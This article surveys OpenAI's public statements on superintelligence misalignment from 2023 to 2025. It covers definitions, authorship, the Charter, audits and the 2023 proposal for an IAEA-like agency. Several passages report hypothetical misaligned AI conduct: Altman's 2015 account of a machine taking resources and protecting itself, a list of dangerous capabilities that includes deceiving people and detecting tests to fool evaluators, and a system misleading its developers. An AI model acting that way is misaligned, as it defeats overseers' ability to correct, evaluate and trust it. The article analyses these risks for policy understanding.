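# OpenAI's public statements on superintelligence misalignment, 2023–2025

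## Which people and documents speak for OpenAI, and what do their terms mean?

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It has usually used AGI to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Between February 2023 and November 2025, the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, published posts and essays about AI much more capable than AGI, and about what could happen if such systems did not do what people intend.

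In July 2023, two of OpenAI's senior researchers wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". In March 2025, the company called the first AGI "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness" in *How we think about safety and alignment*.

The first sentence, signed by two named people, is about superintelligence, while the second, which is unsigned, is about the first AGI. A person could believe both at once, so they don't by themselves show that OpenAI became less afraid. OpenAI may have changed its mind about the danger, or different people may have used different words about different things. To tell which, we need to know what the words mean and who wrote them.

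### The vocabulary

OpenAI has defined AGI in at least three ways. The OpenAI Charter (2018) defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". His *Three Observations* (2025) calls AGI "a weakly defined term" for a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". A system that matched people in many fields but needed constant supervision would meet the 2025 definition but not the 2018 one. These differences make it unclear what Altman meant when he wrote in *Reflections* (January 2025) that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". TIME gave the Charter's definition but noted that no definition is universally accepted.

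OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI", but gives no test or numerical threshold. A footnote in the July 2023 post explains that OpenAI chose the term over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability and to aim at the harder target.

In March 2025, OpenAI described misalignment as AI behavior out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". In misuse, by contrast, the AI does what its user wants, but the user wants something bad. Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* gives social media feeds as a small example of misalignment. According to the essay, the algorithms become extremely good at keeping people scrolling by learning what a person will want in the next few seconds and exploiting something in the brain that overrides what that person wants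 over the long term.

The example is a little awkward, because a feed that holds attention may be doing exactly what its owner wants. Whether it is misaligned depends on whom it should serve, which the March 2025 definition does not specify. Values, instructions, goals and intent can also conflict, even within one person.

Still, the feed shows why the problem grows with capability. A feed can only choose what to put on a screen next, while a system with the same flaw that can write software, spend money and negotiate with people has many more ways to pursue the wrong target. Reach also matters because, as Altman pointed out, a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of users can do a great deal of harm. People did notice what feeds were doing, but they might not notice the same flaw in a system far more capable than its overseers.

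That last worry is also the weak point of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the main techniques for making chatbots behave well. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. The July 2023 post is based on the claim that people will not reliably be able to do this with systems much smarter than themselves.

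Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People who agree on when it starts can disagree completely on how long it lasts. One route to a short takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

"Continuous" is the term most likely to mislead, because continuous progress can be fast. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* described the company's 2025 view as steady, incremental improvement, which sounds slow. A writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long worried about extinction from AI, objected in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that forecasters call progress continuous when new observations fit the trend in past data. A discontinuity is a jump off that trend, which can itself be steep.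 Altman claimed in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. If that held for three years, the cost would fall a thousandfold without any discontinuity.

*Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of a technical safety report, assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability will not make large jumps so long as the inputs, computing power and research effort, rise continuously. It also raises the possibility that AI will speed up AI research so much that developers have very little calendar time to notice problems and react. Both can be true because continuity is measured against inputs rather than time. If AI systems supply the research effort, that effort can grow enormously within months, and capability can rise smoothly with it. For anyone hoping to learn from each system before building the next, the amount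 of calendar time matters more than whether progress is smooth.

### Who is speaking

Formal policies should carry the most weight because they contain conditions that outsiders can check. The two relevant OpenAI policies are the Charter and the Preparedness Framework, which was first issued in December 2023 and sets out how the company tracks and limits severe risks from its models. Even a formal policy can be less binding than it looks. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a law scholar's report on whether anyone can hold AI companies to their missions, opens with the Charter's line that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and a comparable promise from Anthropic. OpenAI's line comes from a page on its website, whereas Anthropic's promise is in its certificate of incorporation.

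Unsigned company posts come next. They include *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) and *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), whose author line reads only "OpenAI". These posts are the closest thing to an agreed company view, but they are also easy to revise. OpenAI called the March 2025 post a "current snapshot" of its thinking and said it was not certain everything in it was correct. When an unsigned post contains the words "we used to view", outsiders can't tell who held that view or whether those people still work at OpenAI.

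Signed posts on the company's site show who held the views in them, but not how many colleagues shared those views. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever signed the May 2023 post on governance. Sutskever and Jan Leike, then head of alignment, signed the one in July. *Planning for AGI and beyond* is harder to attribute to either the company or Altman alone. It uses "we" throughout, but an outside reviewer recalled in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* that Altman had shared a draft of "his OpenAI blog post".

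Altman published *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) and *Machine intelligence, part 2* on his personal blog months before OpenAI existed, and they expressed only his own opinions. It is less clear whether his 2025 essays there speak for him or for the company. In *Reflections*, Altman offered "some personal thoughts" and then used "we" to announce that the company was turning its aim to superintelligence. *Three Observations* opens with OpenAI's mission, thanks three OpenAI researchers for reading drafts, and includes a footnote saying that its loose definition of AGI does not alter the one in OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft. Altman called the footnote silly, but a personal essay would not normally need a footnote about a commercial partner. The technology writer M.G. Siegler remarked that the essay read like an official OpenAI post, and SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness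 as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) reported it as an account of what the company intended to do.

MIRI puts a notice at the top of pieces like the one above, stating that they represent their author's views and not the institute's. None of Altman's 2025 essays has such a notice. They are best read as non-binding statements of where the chief executive wants to take the company.

| Date | Text | Author | Venue | Purpose |
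|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | *Machine intelligence, part 1* and *part 2* | Altman, before OpenAI | Personal blog | Warn of superhuman AI and call for regulation |
| 2018 | OpenAI Charter | OpenAI | Company site | Set principles for pursuing the mission |
| 24 February 2023 | *Planning for AGI and beyond* | Altman | Company site | Explain the strategy for reaching AGI |
| 22 May 2023 | *Governance of superintelligence* | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | Company site | Propose international oversight |
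| 5 July 2023 | *Introducing Superalignment* | Leike, Sutskever | Company site | Announce a research team and recruit for it |
| December 2023 | Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Company policy | Track and limit severe risks |
| January 2025 | *Reflections* | Altman | Personal blog | Look back on two years of ChatGPT |
| 9 February 2025 | *Three Observations* | Altman | Personal blog | Argue from the economics of AI |
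| March 2025 | *How we think about safety and alignment* | Unsigned | Company site | State current safety principles |
| 10 June 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity* | Altman | Personal blog | Describe life during the takeoff |
| 6 November 2025 | *AI progress and recommendations* | "OpenAI" | Company site | Recommend policy to labs and governments |

All three posts from 2023 have named authors, but neither of the 2025 company posts does, which makes July 2023 and March 2025 a poor comparison. In July 2023, Leike and Sutskever were trying to persuade machine-learning experts to leave their current work and join a new team, so they had reason to stress how hard and urgent the problem was. The March 2025 page explains the company's practices to the general public. The tone would differ somewhat even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparing Altman's statements from 2023 with his statements from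 2025 is a fairer test.

### Before 2023

The fairest baseline for Altman dates from early 2015, before OpenAI was announced. He was then president of Y Combinator, a startup incubator, and VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* presented him as someone who generally finds technology over-regulated. OpenAI announced itself on 11 December of that year, a date the company marked in *Ten years* (2025).

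Sam Altman's 2015 post opens by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but much less likely to kill everyone. He argued that a machine could be dangerous without being malicious, because programs pursue whatever goal they are given, often in ways their makers did not predict. Most goals could make use of resources that people are using now. Staying in existence also helps with many goals, so a system might come to protect itself without anyone having asked it to. Altman compared such a machine to people washing their hands, who bear the bacteria no ill will and just want them out of the way.

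Altman said progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", or it might be so gradual that people barely perceive it.

In the second part, he asked governments to regulate. Past a certain checkpoint, developers might have to work only on computers disconnected from networks, get human approval for each round of self-improvement, and submit parts of their code to outside review. He was "not very optimistic" that these measures would prevent anything but accidental errors, since humans would always be the weak link. He granted that such a machine could solve many of humanity's problems, but did not think this was the default outcome. Among the readers he thanked, he singled out Dario Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

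By 2018 Altman's company was one of the developers. Its Charter says OpenAI was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions, so it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI suggested that the promise would typically apply once the rival project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

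This is a remarkable promise for a technology company, but it leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI did not say who decides whether a rival is value-aligned or who estimates its chances of success, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. The clause also applies only when a rival is ahead, so OpenAI never has to act on it while it believes it is in front. Altman cited the clause in February 2023 as one of the ways OpenAI had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

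Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles and omitted the clause. By June 2026, OpenAI (2026) was naming those five as the guide to its work. Instead of promising to assist a rival, Altman wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that the company would no longer step aside. Altman did not say so, and he did not mention the Charter, though he promised in the same text to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change.

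Altman made the last, most quoted and least careful of the early statements in January 2023, when an audience member at an event run by the newsletter StrictlyVC asked him for the best and worst cases for AI. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says...*, quoted his worst case in a Fortune headline as "lights-out for all of us". The machine-made transcript, *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)*, confirms the words and shows that Altman thought them important to say. He then said that in the short term he worried more about "accidental misuse" of a very powerful system than about an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil". He said it was impossible to overstate the importance of safety and alignment work, then argued that work on capabilities and alignment is "almost the same thing".

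The remark is good evidence that Altman thought the worst case was everyone's death, or something close to it, but it tells us little about how he thought that would happen, because he gave no mechanism. The MIRI writer later called the phrase a vague euphemism and asked OpenAI to go back to the clarity of the 2015 posts.

Altman was next asked how far away AGI was. He expected its arrival to be "much blurrier and much more of a gradual transition" than people think. He said the safest world was one where AGI came soon but took off slowly, and he thought that was the world we were heading for. This answer came immediately after his "lights out" warning, two years before OpenAI presented the gradual view as a change in its thinking.

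## What did "Planning for AGI and beyond" say about misalignment in February 2023?

Altman published *Planning for AGI and beyond* on 24 February 2023, about five weeks after the "lights out" remark. Only one sentence in it is directly about a misaligned superintelligence. In most of the rest, he argues that the safest way to reach AGI is to release weaker systems first and learn from them.

### The argument in order

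Altman started with the benefits of AGI, then listed its dangers as "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". The list doesn't name misalignment, which would have to count as an accident. OpenAI did not think it "possible or desirable" for society to stop developing AGI forever, because the upside was so great. This claim rejects only a permanent stop, so somebody who wanted a ten-year pause could agree with it.

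A footnote gave some reasons for optimism. AGI seemed likely to need so much computing power that the world would know who was building it, and language models were surprisingly good at learning from what people write and prefer.

Altman then argued for iterative deployment, reasoning that planning "in a vacuum" would not work because expert predictions about AI had mostly been wrong. OpenAI would release less powerful systems, watch what happened and adjust, to "minimize 'one shot to get it right' scenarios", meaning situations with no chance to recover from a first serious mistake. A gradual transition would also give people time to adapt the economy, write regulation and decide what they wanted from AI while the stakes were still fairly low.

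Altman then addressed people who thought the risks of AGI were fictitious. He wrote that OpenAI would be delighted if they were right, but in the meantime it would "operate as if these risks are existential". This is a promise about conduct and reveals very little about what Altman believed, since someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% could make the same pledge as someone who put it at 50%. The pledge's importance depends on what OpenAI would do differently, and Altman said only that its decisions would need more caution than society usually applies to new technologies, and more than many users would like.

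Gradual release mostly benefits society at large and does little to solve the technical problem of alignment. To address that problem, Altman wrote that OpenAI would need new alignment techniques as models became more powerful, and tests to show when current techniques were failing. In the near term, AI would help people evaluate the outputs of more complex models, and later it would help think of better alignment techniques. This approach, known as scalable oversight, became the core of the Superalignment project five months later.

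"Planning for AGI and beyond" discusses superintelligence near the end. It describes the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". OpenAI used a very similar phrase in 2025 to describe its newer thinking. Altman wrote that the risks could be extraordinary if progress continued from there at the pace of the past decade. He said a "misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world", and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could too.

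Altman's 2023 post did not explain how the harm would come about or why a superintelligence might be misaligned. His 2015 blog post had described machines that pursue badly chosen goals, take resources people need and protect themselves. "Grievous harm" is also vaguer than his wording in 2015 and could include harms far less severe than extinction.

Pairing the two dangers also creates a conflict, because fear of misalignment is a reason to develop AGI slowly, while fear that an autocracy will build it first is a reason to hurry. Altman gave them equal prominence and did not say what OpenAI would do if it had to choose between them.

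"Planning for AGI and beyond" said that AGI capable of accelerating its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. Even if the transition started slowly, OpenAI expected it to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". OpenAI planned to learn from each system before building the next, but it expected the time for learning to shrink just as the systems became most dangerous. Altman wrote that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe and that developers would probably need to slow down together "at critical junctures".

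### What changed between the draft and the post

Altman had shown a draft to several people outside OpenAI, including Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares later published comments on it alongside much of the draft and final wording, but left out some draft passages at Altman's request.

The misalignment sentence is identical in both versions, and Soares had marked it "+1". The pledge to treat the risks as existential is also unchanged. Soares wrote "hooray" next to it, then added in a blunter follow-up that there were strong doubts about whether OpenAI would put it into practice.

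Altman did change some of the claims around them. The draft said that releasing weaker systems would "avoid" a one-shot scenario. Soares objected that it would not, and the final version says "minimize" instead. The draft also said that if the downsides of deployment came to outweigh the upsides, OpenAI would "significantly change our plans". Soares found this too vague and asked for more detail. Altman added the words "around continuous deployment", which made the promise clearer but narrower, since OpenAI could keep it if it stopped releasing new models but kept building them.

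However, the final post added a sentence saying that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase. Soares had complained that work on capabilities is so far ahead of work on alignment that a pause would leave years of alignment research to catch up on.

Altman also cut the draft's definition of aligned models as ones that "reliably follow their users' intentions", so the post warns about a misaligned superintelligence without saying whom it would be misaligned with. The old definition would not have helped much, since the sentence containing that warning also mentions an autocrat's superintelligence, which might follow its user's intentions perfectly. The published post also omits the draft's sentence about OpenAI's earlier plan for alignment research. Soares had said that plan basically would not work unless the early systems were already very aligned.

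The edits can't all be attributed to Soares, because Altman also thanked nine other reviewers, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board. Still, the edits fit Soares's overall verdict that Altman had reworded passages to leave room for more points of view but had not changed his position on the important disagreements. They qualify or clarify the text without changing the strategy.

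### An oil company's climate statement

Scott Alexander made the best-known criticism in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He compared OpenAI's statement to an imaginary one from ExxonMobil, a wonderful statement on climate change. In this scenario, the company has listened to the top environmentalists and promises to do everything they recommend once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might be pleased, and then wonder whether there will be one obvious moment when the threat becomes real, whether that moment has already passed, and why the company plans to keep pumping oil until then.

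Alexander saw an obvious problem with the comparison, which was that every bit of warming does some damage, whereas AI may be harmless until it reaches some level of capability. On that view, a company could reasonably build chatbots now and become careful later. The reply was that harmless chatbots still "burn timeline" by speeding up the whole field and leaving alignment researchers less time. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031. That would leave researchers eight years instead of twenty, though Alexander suspected the forecasters had overreacted.

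OpenAI's behavior also did not look gradual. It had launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and was about to announce GPT-4. A company that really wanted society to adapt would wait between releases until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could from the latest model.

Astral Codex Ten gave reasons both to believe the post and to doubt it. OpenAI had talked about safety since it was founded, and its public promises gave critics something to hold it to. But it had also done more than anyone to start the race that alignment researchers had hoped to avoid, and had never properly explained why. Alexander also remembered FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had recently collapsed in fraud after its likable founder had published many fine statements. The essay recommended that people thank OpenAI, help it make its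 promises firmer, and stay ready for it to break them.

### The best defence

Altman put his argument for hurrying in a footnote. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought, as he had said in January, that the safest combination was short timelines (AGI arriving soon) and a slow takeoff.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is an attempt by two outsiders to make the strongest case for this path, though neither is fully convinced. They concede that long timelines with a slow takeoff would be better still, but argue that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. In 2023 only a handful of companies, all Western and mostly worried about AI risk, were at the frontier, so they could coordinate more easily than a larger and more varied group could later. There was also less of a "compute overhang", meaning computing power that AI developers have not yet put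 to use. If everyone stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, whoever restarted could make a large advance all at once.

The other half of the argument is that a month during takeoff is more valuable than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on the powerful systems they are worried about. One commenter guessed that giving up six months now would gain about three months later. At that rate, the later months would have to be more than twice as valuable for the trade to be worthwhile.

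The obvious objection is that nobody gets to choose a slow takeoff. Another commenter answered with two imaginary worlds. In one, the technology forces a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so hurrying cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is only tricky, so hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, hurrying raises the average chance of survival from 3% to 25%. The numbers are made up, and different ones would give the opposite answer, but the example shows why a person could fear extinction and still want to go faster.

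Alexander had guessed at similar arguments and doubted them. Leads in AI had not lasted, since Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. Alignment researchers said they already had enough work with existing systems. The plan also requires companies that are racing today to act responsibly later, when they will have the most to lose by slowing down.

Altman's later conduct does little to support the defence. By February 2024 he was trying to raise money for AI chip manufacturing. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lists a sudden increase in the capital available for computing among the things that make takeoff less smooth.

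### The promises

If the plan is to be careful later, a lot depends on what OpenAI committed itself to do and when.

| Commitment | Wording | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the deployment plan if its risks outgrow its benefits | "would" | No. OpenAI does the weighing and gave no threshold |
| Submit to independent audits before releasing new systems | "important" | Yes, release by release, given a definition of an audit |
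| Say more about audits later in 2023 | "will" | Yes |
| Get independent review before training future systems | "may be important", "at some point" | No |
| Limit the growth of computing power used for new models | "may be important", "at some point" | No. It gives no rate or date |
| Slow down with other developers at critical junctures | "will likely be important" | No. It does not define a juncture |
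| Raise the ratio of safety progress to capability progress | "important" | No. It gives no way to measure either |

Altman also pointed to existing safeguards, including a nonprofit board that could override for-profit interests. OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the change, called it "a major loss for the public" but acknowledged that the nonprofit had kept its responsibility for safety.

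OpenAI keeps some of its voluntary promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on eight commitments from 2023, based on their public disclosures, and OpenAI came first with 83%. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has since found that the largest AI companies weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It gave OpenAI a C, and the highest grade was a C+.

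The audits are the best test of the February post because they came with a deadline. OpenAI narrowly met it on 18 December 2023, when it published the first Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2023) promised that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit its risk evaluations by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. In the February post, however, OpenAI had described audits before the release of new systems. Under the December policy, audits would happen as often as an internal safety group appointed by OpenAI's leadership decided, or when the leadership or board asked. The auditors would confirm that OpenAI had reported its results accurately, but they had no say over whether to release a model.

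OpenAI next used softer wording in an update on its safety practices, written after the o1-preview model came out in September 2024. It said that it would "explore more opportunities for independent testing".

Meanwhile, outside groups were doing a good deal of testing. Alexander had guessed that the audit passage referred to ARC Evals, a new project to test models for dangerous abilities, which later became the nonprofit METR. That looks like a good guess, because the list of past evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* starts with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude on 17 March 2023, three weeks after Altman's post. The next OpenAI model on the list is GPT-4o, in August 2024, three months after its release. Entries are frequent from then on. METR takes no payment for this work, although companies give it free access to their models.

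OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the work of outside testers. Before GPT-5's release, outside groups tested the model for deception, the ability to work alone for long periods and skill at cyberattacks, and some could read its reasoning. For gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, outsiders reviewed OpenAI's worst-case experiments, and OpenAI changed the experiments in response. Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews their reports before they publish. OpenAI says it does this to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy, but the contract excerpt it released requires its written approval and does not limit its grounds for refusing.

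If the audits Altman had in mind were outside tests of major models, OpenAI has largely done what it said. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing more strictly. Under its definition, outsiders with deep access to confidential information should verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices as a whole, including how it makes decisions and uses its models internally. Brundage and his colleagues wrote that such auditing "does not yet exist" at any company. Taking part in outside assessments was voluntary, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and companies often updated their systems without letting anyone reassess them. Brundage had spent seven years at OpenAI and, Fortune (2026) reported, was launching an institute to push for these stricter audits.

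Five months later, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In an opening note on independence, METR says that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

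## What did OpenAI propose for governing superintelligence in May 2023?

On 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an international authority that could inspect the most advanced AI developers, presumably including OpenAI, in the company's *Governance of superintelligence*. The proposal began to answer a question Altman had left open in February, when he wrote that AGI developers would probably need to slow down together at critical junctures but did not say who would make them do it.

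OpenAI thought it "conceivable" that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. The word "conceivable" commits OpenAI to very little. This description is also close to the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI, so it is hard to tell where AGI stops and superintelligence starts. That matters because the proposed rules would apply only above a threshold.

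OpenAI argued for acting early because of existential risk. Regulators usually learn from accidents. After a plane crash, for example, investigators find the cause and the rules change. Regulators can't rely on this approach if the first accident could leave no one to learn from it, so OpenAI wrote that the world "can't just be reactive". It put superintelligence in the same class as nuclear energy and synthetic biology, and said superintelligence would need special treatment.

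They did not explain how a superintelligence would cause such a catastrophe. The words "alignment" and "misalignment" do not appear in the post, and a reader could imagine either terrorists with a powerful tool or a machine pursuing goals nobody meant to give it. These two dangers call for different remedies. An inspector can look for a secret data center, but would find it much harder to catch a system that misleads its own developers, who would pass on its misleading answers in good faith.

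### The three proposals

OpenAI first proposed that the leading developers coordinate in one of two ways. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join. Developers in the project would have less reason to race each other, but the project would hold an alarming amount of power. Alternatively, developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, with a new organization to back the agreement.

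The post gave no rate for this cap and no way to measure capability. If developers used computing power as a stand-in and let it double every year, they could use thirty-two times as much after five years. Such a cap would never require developers to stop. It would lengthen the time between one system and the next, but capability could still grow faster than computing power, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount.

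In November 2026, Altman and Brockman returned to the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, this time proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Unlike a growth cap, this could halt development. They also suggested using perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text, as a measure. But as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

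The second and best-known proposal was for "something like an IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The AI agency would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies would first adopt some of its likely requirements voluntarily, and individual countries would follow. The agency would deal only with existential risk and let national governments decide questions such as what an AI may say.

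The choice of threshold matters because a regulator can see a large data center and its electricity use in advance, but nobody can measure a model's capability until the model exists. Scholefield and colleagues (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, accepted computing power as the best "initial filter" for finding risky models, but only as a filter. They wanted regulators to be free to add other measures and cloud companies to be required to report how much computing their customers use.

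The third proposal was to develop "the technical capability to make a superintelligence safe", which OpenAI called an open research question. The post covers it in two sentences, although the other two proposals depend on it. Coordination would give researchers time to develop that capability, and inspectors could check a company against a safety standard only once someone knew what the standard should be.

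Researchers had begun working on what inspectors might test for. Three days after the post, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several nonprofits published a list of nine dangerous capabilities, described in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (Kahn, 2023). The capabilities included deceiving people, building other AI systems, and detecting when a test is under way, which would let a model fool its evaluators. The list was far more specific about what could go wrong than anything Altman and his co-authors had written that week.

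### Would an IAEA for AI work?

Quartz immediately pointed out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the model for OpenAI's proposal, has a mixed record. North Korea joined in 1974, then threw out inspectors and left in 1994. In 2019 the agency's director general said it was struggling to keep up with inspections as budgets shrank and nuclear technology spread. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects later critics' objections specific to AI: AI moves faster than institutions do, private companies play a leading part in it, and there has been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima to make governments agree about the danger.

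Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defended the IAEA model while conceding that nobody had offered a substantive version of it in 2023. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. They are now extensive and intrusive, and 178 of the UN's 193 member states belong to the agency. This growth is a fair reply to the charge that the IAEA failed, but it is less reassuring about speed, since the agency had decades to grow and OpenAI's post allowed for as little as ten years.

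Altman was still raising the idea in February 2026, when he told a summit in India that the world may need something like an IAEA for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). OpenAI's formal proposals moved away from it, first in the company's November 2025 policy recommendations and then in a September 2026 plan for global standards. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that these standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into law. This is a much weaker measure than the agency with power to restrict deployment that OpenAI proposed in 2023, when its models were much less capable.

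### Below the threshold

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted to let companies and open-source projects build models below "a significant capability threshold" without this kind of regulation, "including burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They argued that the systems of the time carried risks comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that holding them to the same standards as dangerous systems would take attention away from the dangerous ones.

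OpenAI did not say where the threshold for international oversight would be. Six days earlier, Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency to license large-scale models, with safety standards and audits, so presumably some models far short of superintelligence would need a national license.

In *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2023) read the exemption as a request that nobody check whether AI companies follow the basic good practice expected of anyone who sells a product. The heavy rules above the threshold would fall on whoever came close to catching OpenAI, which was already in the lead and could best afford them.

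Bryson's first charge goes a little too far. The post exempted weaker models from the regime it described and left them to "society's likely approaches", which could include ordinary product law. But it did single out licenses and audits as burdensome, and those are two of the main ways to check on a company. The second charge is hard to refute, because a sincere safety rule and a rule designed to protect the leading company would look much the same to outsiders.

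Altman's behavior that week helped the critics. He told reporters in London that OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, whose draft required developers to list the copyrighted material in their training data. By 26 May he had reversed himself and written that the company had no plans to leave. A person can sincerely fear future AI systems and still dislike rules for current ones, but that position was also convenient for a company selling current systems.

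### The argument that nobody can stop it

"Governance of superintelligence" gave two reasons for building superintelligence even though it might kill everyone: it would lead to a much better world, and it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop" its creation. The case depends mostly on the second reason, but the post's whole argument for that reason is one sentence long.

"Governance of superintelligence" argues that the upside of superintelligence is so great that somebody will always want to build it. But that upside depends on the system doing what people intend, which the post calls an unsolved problem. A government that took this problem seriously would see little to gain from finishing first. Waiting would hurt people who would have benefited in the meantime, but it wouldn't mean giving up the benefits altogether.

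The next premise is that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year. This is the best of the premises, because small groups will eventually be able to build superintelligence within any fixed limit on computing power. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues for closing off the path to superintelligence, offers a partial answer in which an international agency sets the limit and lowers it as algorithms improve. But each reduction would restrict more people with more ordinary computers, so this looks like a way to delay superintelligence by years or decades rather than ban it permanently.

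The number of developers is also rising fast. OpenAI had contributed a good deal to that rise, as Alexander had complained in March, but the premise can be true whoever is to blame. *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023) quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak about its dangers, as saying that if people in America stopped, "people in China wouldn't". This is a strong objection to the US stopping alone, but it is weaker against stopping by agreement. *Keep the Future Human* proposes an agreement that would begin with the US, China and the other countries that make advanced chips, then deny high-end hardware to countries that refused to join.

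The last premise, that superintelligence is "inherently part of the technological path we are on", comes close to assuming the conclusion. Whether the path leads there depends partly on what people fund and what governments allow.

For these reasons, "Governance of superintelligence" concludes that stopping development would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might not work anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the post's second proposal, an agency that would inspect every project above a threshold. The agency would first have to find those projects, and if it could find them, it could tell them to stop. The post also says that tracking computing power and energy "could go a long way", which fits Altman's February footnote about how visible AGI projects would be. If so, stopping them would require monitoring data centers rather than everybody.

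The technology for this is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the international proposals all depend on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade", such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Their absence is as much a problem for a ban as for OpenAI's inspectorate. Some of the company's leaders now want such tools. Senior figures from OpenAI signed a 2026 statement, reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, asking the US government to help develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

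The argument is also incomplete, because the reasons given show that stopping would be difficult but not that it would be *risky*. The worry about a compute overhang could support that claim, but the post does not mention it. The post also does not compare the chance that a ban fails with the chance that alignment fails. Like the February post, it argues only against a permanent stop.

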